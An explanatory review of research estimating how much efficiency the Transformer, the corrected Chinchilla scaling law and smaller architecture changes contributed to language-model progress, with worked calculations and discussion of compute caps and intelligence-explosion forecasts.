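The Transformer began as a translation system, and the training costs of its predecessors allow a comparison that needs no scaling exponent. Hernandez and Brown started with Seq2Seq, a recurrent translation system from 2014 that used about 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP. The smaller of the two original Transformers used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP in all, and matched Seq2Seq at translating English into French about 20% of the way through its training. The gain is then

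4.0 × 10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18) = 61

They also compared the Transformer with GNMT, Google's recurrent translation system from 2016. GNMT used 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, and the larger Transformer matched it after 68% of a run of 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, a gain of only 9. Both calculations are sound, but the gain of 61 covers three years of progress in translation, while the gain of 9 covers one. Dividing 61 by 9 gives a rough estimate that recurrent systems became seven times more efficient between 2014 and 2016, and the Transformer shouldn't get credit for that part of the 61. The estimate is rough because the two comparisons use different performance levels.

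Sanderson and colleagues used similar figures to estimate a range of 20 to 50. For the lower end, they divided the 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP of a leading earlier system by the smaller Transformer's 3.3 × 10^18, which gives 23. For the upper end, they compared the larger Transformer with a system that used 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which gives 52. That second system was an ensemble of convolutional networks rather than LSTMs. Ensembles use a lot of extra compute for a little extra accuracy, so the 52 is a poor measure of the gain from replacing LSTMs.

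Gundlach and colleagues also misattribute the figure of 61. They write that Ho and colleagues attribute a 60-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. In the first version of their paper, Ho and colleagues mention a gain of 61 only as an example from Hernandez and Brown, just before giving their own estimate of 7.2. Gundlach and colleagues cite the 60 to argue that their own estimate for 2017, about 77, is only slightly higher than earlier ones. But 77 is ten times the actual estimate of Ho and colleagues and is above the top of their interval.

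### Training both architectures at many sizes

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers to see whether the gap between them changes with compute. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs between 1.6 million and 20.5 million. All the models were trained on C4, a large collection of web text, with the same tokenizer, passages of 128 tokens, and 40 training tokens per parameter. The "Modern" Transformers use today's standard components, and the "Retro" ones use roughly the 2017 versions of four of them.

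The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. At each of 11 sizes, they tried eight learning rates in short runs, using 5% of the data that scaling laws recommend. They fitted a curve to the results to find the best rate for that size, then used the trend across sizes to set the rate for each full run.

For the LSTM, they followed a strong 2017 recipe from other researchers. They used a single layer, which beat two layers at every scale they tested and improved faster with compute. They left out the recipe's dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to keep it from memorizing a small dataset. There was too much web text for memorization to be a problem, and training without dropout lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. The baseline is therefore stronger than an exact copy of the 2017 recipe would have been.

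They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 from every result and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute, from 10^16 FLOP upward. The fitted reducible losses are:

- Modern Transformer: 86.2 · C^(-0.093)
- Retro Transformer: 74.9 · C^(-0.089)
- LSTM: 39.7 · C^(-0.067)

The LSTM's loss falls more slowly as compute increases, so the gain depends on the target loss. The Modern Transformer needs 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. These gains come from the fitted lines. Using the individual training curves instead would lower the first gain to 5.9.

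Extending the lines to the compute of a typical notable model in 2017 gives a gain of about 77. For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of 352, but for a different Transformer from the one used for the 7.9 and 29 figures. This one has the Retro design, and its compute is divided between model size and data by the "Kaplan" rule, a 2020 recommendation that later work corrected. They estimate that the correction was worth a further factor of 3.7 in 2023, which would make the same design about 1,300 times more efficient than an LSTM.

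| Source | Comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Transformers and all other architectures, 10^25 FLOP | 7.2 (3.3–45.7) |
| Hernandez and Brown | Seq2Seq (2014), translation | 61 |
| Hernandez and Brown | GNMT (2016), translation | 9 |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Leading earlier translation systems | 20–50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM, reducible loss of 3.4 | 7.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM, reducible loss of 2.5 | 29 |
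| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM, extrapolated to 2017 compute | About 77 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM and Retro Transformer with Kaplan rule, extrapolated to 2023 compute | 352 |

Scale explains only part of the spread. Most of the models behind the 7.2 estimate used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. On the fitted lines, even an LSTM at the bottom of that range needs about 20 times more compute than a Transformer with the same loss. The regression may give a lower figure because it compares Transformers with every kind of earlier model, including ones better than a plain LSTM. The Transformer's effect is also hard to separate from the general improvement over time, because all the Transformers come from the later years.

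### Rebuilding the 22,000-fold total

With these figures, Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' trend implies for the years up to 2023. They multiplied three factors:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

(The rounded factors give slightly more.) The factor of 2.6 covers smaller changes to the Transformer, including mixture-of-experts, which uses only part of the network for each token. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of this total, or 88% together with the corrected scaling rule.

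That leaves a 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000. The researchers left out better training data, for which they found estimates of up to 3-fold, and better tokenizers, at about 1.7-fold, because both numbers are very uncertain. Including them would close most of the gap. Improvements to recurrent networks before 2017 might explain some of the rest, since the LSTM baseline already uses a well-tuned recipe from that year.

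Closing the gap completely would still be weak confirmation, because the 22,000 is an extrapolation with an uncertainty range so wide that almost any total would have been consistent with it.

The paper's main total also fell by about half between versions, though the basic method stayed the same. The latest version has 3,360. The first version, from 2025, had 6,930 for the same period and 21,400 for the period up to 2025, of which 846 came from the Transformer and nearly 10 from the corrected scaling rule. The largest LSTM in the first version had 11.2 million parameters, a little over half as many as in the revision, which may or may not explain the drop. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper in 2026, has the older 6,930, and Forethought's note from August 2026 uses the older 21,400.

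### Extending the lines to 2023

The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and trained on about 820 million tokens, which is about 10^17 FLOP by the usual approximation. The fit starts at 10^16, so the LSTM's slope comes from results that span only about a factor of ten in compute. Even the 29-fold gain requires some extrapolation, because the LSTM line doesn't reach a reducible loss of 2.5 until almost 10^18 FLOP.

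The 2023 estimate requires far more extrapolation. Anson Ho, who reviewed the first version in Epoch AI's newsletter, described it as an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude, from experiments of up to 10^18 FLOP to models of 10^23. The LSTM fit has to be extrapolated even further. On the published fits, the 1,300-fold gain means that an LSTM needs about 10^25 FLOP to reach the same loss as a Transformer with about 10^22 FLOP. That LSTM would use 100 million times more compute than the largest one in the experiment.

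Small changes in slope have large effects over such distances. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by increasing and decreasing the difference between the two exponents, 0.026, by a quarter. When they kept the loss at 10^16 FLOP as measured and changed only the slope from there, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they instead kept the coefficients of the power laws fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The first test is fairer, because the second also changes the predicted losses at scales where the researchers had measured them. In both tests, the Transformer and the corrected scaling rule accounted for most of the total.

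A quarter of 0.026 is 0.0065, much more than the statistical error in the exponents, which is at most 0.001. But that error only describes how well a line fits these runs, and doesn't cover the possibility that a better-tuned LSTM would follow a steeper line. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, and point out that the field needed years to learn how to scale Transformers. For example, the leading laboratory that produced the Kaplan rule got the balance between model size and data wrong for Transformers, even though everyone was studying them.

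The settings may also have handicapped the LSTM, because its training signal reaches back only 32 tokens at a time, although each passage has 128. Larger LSTMs might have made better use of a longer reach. On the other hand, passages of 128 tokens are short by current standards, and longer ones would widen the gap if Transformers have a bigger advantage on long text, as Ho and colleagues suspect.

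Earlier research is divided on whether architecture changes the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models in which Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs did, which supports their result. They also cite several studies that found little difference in exponents between architectures, and the exponents of their own two Transformers also differed little.

The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute is fairly good for small models, where the LSTM and Transformer slopes clearly differ. The value of 352 is much less certain. If the LSTM's true exponent were 0.0735 instead of 0.067, the Transformer would still be the most valuable single change in the reconstruction, but its value at 2023 compute would be in the tens.

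### Measuring progress against different references

Gundlach and colleagues use a hypothetical developer to show that a rate of algorithmic progress depends on the reference recipe. The developer stops doing research on algorithms and only trains larger and larger Modern Transformers with mixture-of-experts, using the same recipe each time and increasing compute in line with the historical growth in training runs.

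Measured against an LSTM, the compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year, because the gap between the LSTM and the newer recipe widens as models get larger. After five years the recipe looks more than 11 times better than it did at the start. Measured against a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, the gain stays at 2 every year, assuming mixture-of-experts has a fixed value, so the yearly rate of progress is zero. Measured against a Transformer that follows the Kaplan rule, the rate changes from year to year, because the compute lost by following that rule depends on scale.

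All of these rates are correct for the same series of models. In this example, progress would stop immediately if compute stopped growing, but someone who sees only the first rate could conclude that researchers are making steady discoveries and expect progress to continue.

Gundlach and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in the real data. The compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so a gain that depends on compute would have looked like a gain that depends on time. If larger Transformers benefited more from their size than Ho and colleagues' shared exponents allow, the date term would have absorbed some of the difference. The data on the 231 models aren't enough to tell whether this happened, because formulas with changing exponents fitted them almost as well.

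An estimate of a single finding's value is therefore incomplete without a reference and a level of compute. The value can also keep rising after publication. By these estimates, the Transformer was worth several times more in 2023 than in 2017 because people built larger computers and spent more on training.

### What Forethought and Anson Ho conclude

Forethought used the first version's figures to estimate how fast algorithms would have improved if compute had stayed constant. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer, so without it the doubling time would be much longer.

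This affects proposals to limit the largest training runs. Forethought discusses a draft international agreement that would cap runs at 10^24 FLOP and also restrict research on algorithms, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If much of that fall happened only because runs were growing, the cap would stay effective for longer than the agreement's drafters assumed, and there would be less reason to restrict research. The cap would apply to developers who already use Transformers, so the relevant rate is that of progress over current recipes, whereas the historical rate partly measures progress over LSTMs.

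Another proposal, *AI 2040*, would let the largest runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts that this would work, because findings that depend on scale become easier to notice as runs grow. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a bad implementation would beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100, compared with 1,000 for a good one, and researchers could hardly miss it.

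Forethought calls the evidence "moderate" that slowing algorithmic progress won't work while compute grows, and "weak" that past progress is a poor guide to the future. The experiments measure only pretraining loss. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning, which now contributes much of what models can do, probably depends on scale too, but it knows of no conclusive measurement.

Forethought also thinks the share of gains that depend on scale could be higher than Gundlach and colleagues estimate. They give mixture-of-experts a constant value of 2, but two later studies cited by Forethought found gains that grow with compute, about 7 at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20 at 10^20 FLOP in the other. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that gains from newer versions of mixture-of-experts may depend on scale, but they exclude these versions because they came after the period under study.

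Forethought and Ho both apply the results to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho writes that existing models of such an explosion leave out growth in training compute as a source of software progress, and so overstate the contribution of research effort. This was one reason Ho came to consider an explosion less likely. Forethought thinks the results could count for or against an explosion. Progress at constant compute was slower than people had believed, which suggests that it would stay slow. But if larger runs make new kinds of findings possible, there might be far more to discover in an explosion that began with much more compute than today's than past progress would suggest.

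Ho also has reservations about the experiments, which one group ran at small scale. Gains might depend on scale differently in larger models, and the experiments don't test better data or post-training. The first version's results imply a gain of 2.23 times a year, well below Ho's best guess of 10, though Ho thinks the two numbers measure somewhat different things. In early 2026, Ho pointed out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with gains that depend on scale. Ho considers better data a more likely cause, and adds that it could make the loss curves steeper, in which case its value would depend on scale too.

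## Compute-optimal training: the value of a corrected scaling law

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been choosing models that were too large. Their correction changed how to divide compute between model size and data without adding a component to the Transformer, so its value comes entirely from knowledge about training. A formula for the loss is enough to estimate that value without training new models.

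### The old rule and the new one

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. By this rule, a developer with ten times more compute should train a model more than five times larger on less than twice as much text. They advised training very large models and stopping long before the loss levels off.

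Over the next two years, the largest models got much bigger, but they were trained on about the same amount of data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion. All three were trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways. First, they took the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and found the size at the bottom of the resulting valley-shaped loss curve. Third, they fitted the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to all the runs. The best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively,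 so model size and data should grow at about the same rate. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter.

To test the new rule, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and Gopher scored 60.0%. Some of that difference may come from Chinchilla's different optimizer and slightly different data mix. Because the two models used equal compute, their scores don't directly show how much compute the new rule saves.

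### Why the first estimate was wrong

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the old result and then removed its suspected errors one at a time. They used more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size changed as follows:

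| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 setup | 0.835 |
| Final layer's compute included | 0.706 |
| Shorter warmup as well | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.571 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each model size, without decay | 0.497 |

The first correction is to count the compute used by the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left it out. In Porian and colleagues' models, this layer accounts for about 10% of the compute for the largest model and about 90% for the smallest. Leaving it out therefore made small models look much smaller and less compute-intensive than they were, so the best model size appeared to grow faster with compute than it does.

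Warmup is the early part of training, when the learning rate rises gradually. In the 2020 setup it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. This was longer than the whole optimal run for some small models, so they needed extra data to finish warmup. The last correction mostly concerned batch size, the amount of text processed between updates. The standard batch was so large that small models got only a few hundred updates.

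Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the learning-rate schedule, but matching it to each run moved the exponent by only 0.03.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found much of the answer without a large experiment. They used the 2022 loss formula to simulate models of the sizes in the 2020 study and, like that study, left out the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary. This gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the 2020 study's 0.73. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

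Counting is important in both explanations, but they differ on whether it is enough. Porian and colleagues point out that 0.73 was already an adjusted figure and that the raw exponent in the 2020 paper was 0.88. Counting alone doesn't explain the raw figure. All of these errors matter less as models grow, so they most affected the small experiments that researchers used to extrapolate to large models.

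### Deriving the gain

With compute fixed at C = 6ND, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N), and the loss depends only on N. Setting its derivative to zero gives

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

At the best split, a 1% increase in model size lowers the loss by the same amount as a 1% increase in data. If α and β are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)^(1/α) at every scale. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives an example in which both exponents are 0.35 and B must be about 2.85 times A for the ratio to be 20.

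In general, the best model size is

N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

and the reducible loss at the best split falls as C^(-γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β).

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the constants and found

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens correspond to 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula gives a penalty of 0.059 for its finite size and 0.132 for its finite data, which add up to a reducible loss of 0.191. The data penalty is more than twice the size penalty, so GPT-3 had too little training data for its size.

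The cheapest way to reach the same loss divides the 0.191 into 0.098 for size and 0.093 for data. Solving each term separately gives a model with 41 billion parameters and 777 billion tokens, which takes 1.92 × 10^23 FLOP. The compute-equivalent gain is

3.15 / 1.92 = 1.64

If GPT-3's developers had instead kept their budget and used the best split, they would have trained a 53-billion-parameter model on 990 billion tokens. This would have lowered the predicted loss from 2.009 to 1.992.

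### Why the gain grows with compute

The saving depends only on how oversized the model is for its budget. If a model is *s* times larger than the best size, it has *s* times too little data, and

gain = [(β · s^(-α) + α · s^β) / (α + β)]^((α+β)/(αβ))

With the refitted constants, correcting the size of a model that is twice the best size gives an effective-compute gain of only 1.19x. GPT-3 was 3.3 times the best size, which gives the 1.64x gain. For a model ten times the best size, the gain is 5.6x.

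The old rule and the refitted optimum agree at roughly 10^19 FLOP, within the range of the experiments behind the old rule. Beyond that point, the old rule increases model size with training compute C as C^0.73, while the best size grows as C^0.51. The ratio of the model's size to the best size therefore grows by a factor of 1.65 with each tenfold increase in compute. For a developer who follows the old rule exactly, the effective-compute gain from switching is about 1.4× at 10^21 FLOP, 2.3× at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and 5.4× at GPT-3's compute.

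Both recipes use the same architecture, so the exponents α and β are the same throughout. But the old rule increases data so slowly that the data penalty falls only as about C^(-0.10), while the reducible loss under the best split falls as C^(-0.18). On a logarithmic plot, the old recipe's loss curve bends away from the new recipe's straight line.

### How closely developers followed the old rule

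Gundlach and colleagues assume that developers followed the old rule exactly. They get 3.7 for 2023 by putting the rule's model sizes and token counts into the 2022 formula at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Ho and colleagues give 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and summarize this as 2 to 4 for frontier models.

The value of 1.64 for GPT-3 is lower because of both the split of compute and the fitted constants. The table shows both sets of constants applied to real models and to the old rule, which separates the two effects.

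| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Gain, refitted constants | Gain, original constants as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | about 780 billion | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| Old rule at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 50 billion | 43 billion | 2.3 | 3.7 |
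| Old rule at GPT-3's compute | 513 billion | 102 billion | 5.4 | 11 |

GPT-3's developers didn't follow the rule exactly. The rule, as Gundlach and colleagues write it, recommends a model almost three times larger than GPT-3, trained on a third of the data. Kaplan and colleagues noted that hardware constraints usually lead researchers to train smaller models for longer than is most efficient. Gundlach and colleagues say they don't know which recipe many developers used, so they don't treat their figure as causal evidence.

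Ho and colleagues, by contrast, say that GPT-3 and PaLM were close to the old recommendations, at 1.7 and 1.44 tokens per parameter. The disagreement may arise because the 2020 paper contains more than one formula. Its direct rule for model size gives 0.2 tokens per parameter at GPT-3's compute. Minimizing its formula for loss in terms of model size and data at the same budget gives about 137 billion parameters and 380 billion tokens, which is much closer to GPT-3. However, that formula was meant to describe training on a limited dataset, not to divide a compute budget between model size and data.

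Porian and colleagues describe the old rule as influential in determining the size of GPT-3 and several later models. However, real models are a better reference than the rule for valuing the correction, because the correction can only save compute that developers actually wasted. With the refitted constants, the four real models in the table give gains of 1.6 to 2.9.

### How uncertain the constants are

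The original constants came from a faulty fit. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over their runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too early. Besiroglu and colleagues noticed that the reported confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The faulty fit also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20 and the other two methods supported roughly that ratio.

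Rounding the constants added to the error. The published value of β was 0.28, but a comment in the paper's source file gave 0.2849. That difference changes the data penalty by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. The gain for GPT-3 is 2.4 with the unrounded original constants, and rounding alone raises it to 3.0.

Gundlach and colleagues use the rounded values, so their 3.7 is probably too high. The refitted constants give 2.3 for the same comparison. The lower value wouldn't change the total in their reconstruction of past progress, because the difference would be credited to the Transformer.

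The refit has weaknesses too. Besiroglu and colleagues didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 runs from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart, with each loss accurate to about 0.01. The predicted difference in loss between GPT-3 and the best model for its budget is only 0.016. Errors in individual points partly cancel out over 240 runs, but the gain still depends on this very small difference.

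They also excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute. The formula poorly describes models trained on so few tokens per parameter, and the old rule would produce such a model at GPT-3's compute. The estimate of 5.4 for that case may therefore be too low.

The best ratio of tokens to parameters is also uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues find that ratios from 4 to 40 are consistent with their fit at 10^26 FLOP or more. At GPT-3's compute, their central estimate is about 19. If the true ratio were 10 and the exponents stayed the same, the gain would be 1.3, and if it were 40, the gain would be 2.3. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats the familiar ratio of 20 as a calibration based on real training runs rather than a value derived neatly from the fitted constants.

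Even the form of the equation is open to question. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with an alternative that links model size and data differently. When the researchers fitted both formulas to an L-shaped selection of runs, the alternative had about a sixth as much error far outside the fitted range, but when they fitted both to the full set of runs, the two were almost equally accurate in that region. Spreading the experiments better may therefore matter more than changing the equation.

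### When developers train past the optimum

The best split minimizes training compute, but running a model also takes compute, and a smaller model takes less. Developers therefore often train small models on far more text than the 2022 rule recommends. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes this as optimizing for a budget that includes running the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter as deliberately overtrained to reduce the compute needed to run them.

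Under the refitted formula, a model with about 14 billion parameters, trained on 4.3 trillion tokens, should match GPT-3's loss. Training it takes 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice as much as the 41-billion-parameter model and 17% more than GPT-3. By training compute alone, its gain over GPT-3 is 0.85, so it looks worse than GPT-3.

But running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so running the small model takes a twelfth as much compute as running GPT-3 and about a third as much as running the 41-billion-parameter model. After about 3.3 trillion tokens of use, the small model has made up for the extra compute used to train it compared with the 41-billion-parameter model. At that point, GPT-3 would have used about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for training and running combined, and the small model about 4.6 × 10^23, a gain of about 3.2 in total compute.

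These figures assume that the formula still holds at 300 tokens per parameter, but its constants depend heavily on which ratios the fitted runs cover. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports values of A of about 4.3 million and 239 from two experimental designs on the same Wikipedia data. A change in α can offset much of such a difference within the range of the experiments, but may not outside it. A developer who plans to overtrain a model therefore can't rely on constants fitted to runs near 20 tokens per parameter and needs test runs at high ratios.

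## Small changes to the Transformer recipe, tested alone and together

Most findings about training are worth far less than the Transformer or the corrected scaling law. Since 2017, researchers have replaced many parts of the original Transformer, one at a time. Multiplying the gains from each replacement can overstate the value of a modern recipe by a factor of nearly three.

### What the components do

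A Transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, and each layer adds its output to these numbers. Normalization keeps them at a steady size. Layer normalization subtracts their average and divides by their spread, while RMSNorm skips the subtraction. The original Transformer normalized the running total after each layer added to it (post-norm). Modern recipes usually normalize only the input to each layer (pre-norm), which tends to make training more stable.

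Attention ignores the order of tokens, so the network needs position information from another source. The original recipe added a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values to each token. Rotary position encoding instead rotates the lists of numbers that attention compares by an angle that depends on each token's position, so the comparison reflects the distance between two tokens.

Transformers also have feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and use an activation function, a curve that lets the network learn nonlinear relationships. GeLU applies one fixed curve. In SwiGLU, a gated version, the layer computes two sets of numbers and multiplies them, so that one set controls how much of the other passes through.

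A learning-rate schedule raises the learning rate early in training and then lowers it. The common schedules differ mainly in the shape of the decline.

### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tested these components on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. They swapped one component at a time for an alternative and tried at least three learning rates for each version. They compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

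| Modern choice | Alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each layer | RMSNorm after each layer | 1.87 |
| Rotary encoding | Sine and cosine encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalization, also before each layer | 1.09 |
| Cosine schedule | Other common schedules | Under 1.05 |

Changing the optimizer was also worth less than a factor of two. The researchers point out that the value of rotary encoding probably depends on the length of the text, and their passages had only 128 tokens. They cite another estimate of 10–30%.

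Gundlach and colleagues compared whole recipes to find out whether these gains change with scale, using the Modern and Retro Transformers from their LSTM experiments. The Retro version reverts the activation function, normalization, position encoding and schedule together. The two versions have nearly equal scaling exponents, which imply that the joint gain grows by about 10% with each tenfold increase in compute. Such slow growth is hard to notice in small experiments, but it would slightly more than double the gain between 10^15 and 10^23 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as constant and conclude that no single component changes the exponent much. That conclusion is plausible but doesn't strictly follow, because one component could make the scaling curve steeper while another made it flatter.

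### Why the separate gains don't multiply

The gains in the table, with about 1.03 for the schedule, multiply to 3.55. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared the two complete recipes at a loss of 5.3, the Modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one.

The researchers also compared the models starting from the LSTM. At a loss of 5.3 (a reducible loss of 3.4), the Modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. The step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer is worth about 6, and multiplying it by the separate gains predicts a total of 21.7. This prediction is 2.7 times too high, the same ratio as 3.55 to 1.33. The researchers measured the step from the LSTM as a whole, so the entire discrepancy comes from the changes made after 2017 and isn't independent evidence of interaction.

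Moving only the normalization back to its old position reduces efficiency by a factor of 1.87, whereas reverting all the changes together reduces it by a factor of 1.33. A modern recipe with this one old feature would therefore be 1.4 times less efficient than a recipe made up entirely of old parts. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T.

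Extrapolation may also explain part of the discrepancy. The joint figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from lines fitted to runs of at least 10^16 FLOP, but a Transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 with about 10^15. In a footnote, the researchers report that the individual training curves give 2.7 and 5.9 instead. A joint gain of 2.7 is much closer to the predicted 3.55, and it makes reverting everything worse than reverting any single part, as one would expect. The product of the separate gains is still too high, but perhaps by 30% rather than by a factor of 2.7.

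This affects their reconstruction of past progress, in which smaller changes to the Transformer contribute a factor of 2.6, roughly 1.33 times an assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts. Using the training-curve figure would raise the total to about 5.4.

### Adding a component and removing it

Separate gains can multiply to more than the joint gain for different reasons, depending on how researchers measured them. Suppose two components do nothing on their own but together give a gain of 1.5x. Removing either one loses the whole gain, so multiplying the results of the two removal tests gives 2.25x. If instead each component gives 1.5x on its own and the other then adds nothing, adding each one separately to the old recipe also gives a product of 2.25x, while removal tests give each component a value of 1x, meaning no gain.

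The joint gain is 1.5 in both cases, and the Shapley rule gives each component a share of the square root of 1.5, or 1.22, even though the components depend on each other in one case and are redundant in the other. Gundlach and colleagues measured removals, so their result suggests that modern components depend on each other. They didn't add single components to the Retro recipe, which would have tested this directly.

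Sanderson and colleagues added components to a simpler model, nanoGPT, which is a small open-source version of OpenAI's GPT-2. They trained it at about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. They calculated the gain as 50,000 divided by the number of steps the changed model needed to match the baseline's final loss. If the changed model never matched that loss, they used its own best loss as the target for both models.

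| Change to the baseline | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three of the above | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention calculates ordinary attention with less movement of data in and out of a chip's slower memory. Since its gain in the larger model is 1.00, the joint gain of 1.80 can be divided between normalization and rotary encoding alone:

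- Layer normalization is worth 1.42 if it comes first and 1.80/1.35 = 1.33 if it comes second. Its Shapley value is the geometric average, 1.38.
- Rotary encoding is worth 1.35 if it comes first and 1.80/1.42 = 1.27 if it comes second, which gives 1.31.

The two shares multiply to 1.80. In this experiment, removing a component from the combination would lose slightly less than adding it alone gains, so their benefits partly overlap. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that the combined result reflects cooperative effects, but at both sizes the joint gain is about 5–6% below the product of the separate gains, a difference that chance variation between runs could explain.

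The researchers had also estimated a gain of about 1.7 for each component from earlier papers. For rotary encoding, they compared a 65-million-parameter model with BERT, which has 110 million parameters and scored similarly after the same number of steps. Their figure for layer normalization comes from an LSTM that needed about 60% as many steps with it as without.

### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

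Sanderson and colleagues used these experiments to support a distinction between compute-independent advances, which give similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent advances, which help little or even hurt at low compute but give large gains at high compute. They put layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention in the first group, and the Transformer, mixture-of-experts, sparse attention and multi-query attention in the second.

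The experiments support this only weakly. The joint gain from the supposedly independent changes fell from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model roughly doubled in size. The published results for the dependent changes are also inconsistent. In the larger model, multi-query and sparse attention both reached a lower loss than the baseline, so by the researchers' own definition their gains should be at least 1, but the reported gains are 0.93 and 0.96.

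Josephson (2025), who co-wrote the paper, concluded from this work in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and that this would make a software intelligence explosion harder. Multi-query attention was one of the main examples.

Multi-query attention is a poor example, because its purpose is to make models cheaper to run. In ordinary attention, each of many parallel "heads" stores its own record of the earlier tokens. Multi-query attention makes all the heads share one record, so the model has much less to store and reread as it generates text. In the original 2019 experiments, which Sanderson and colleagues describe, training speed hardly changed, but the time to generate a token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. Training loss doesn't measure this benefit at any model size.

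Researchers could also predict the benefit without a large training run. If 48 heads share one record, the stored data shrinks 48-fold, and a researcher can calculate the saving for a model that hasn't been built. The saving becomes more valuable as models get larger and texts get longer, but that doesn't make the idea hard to find or test at small scale.

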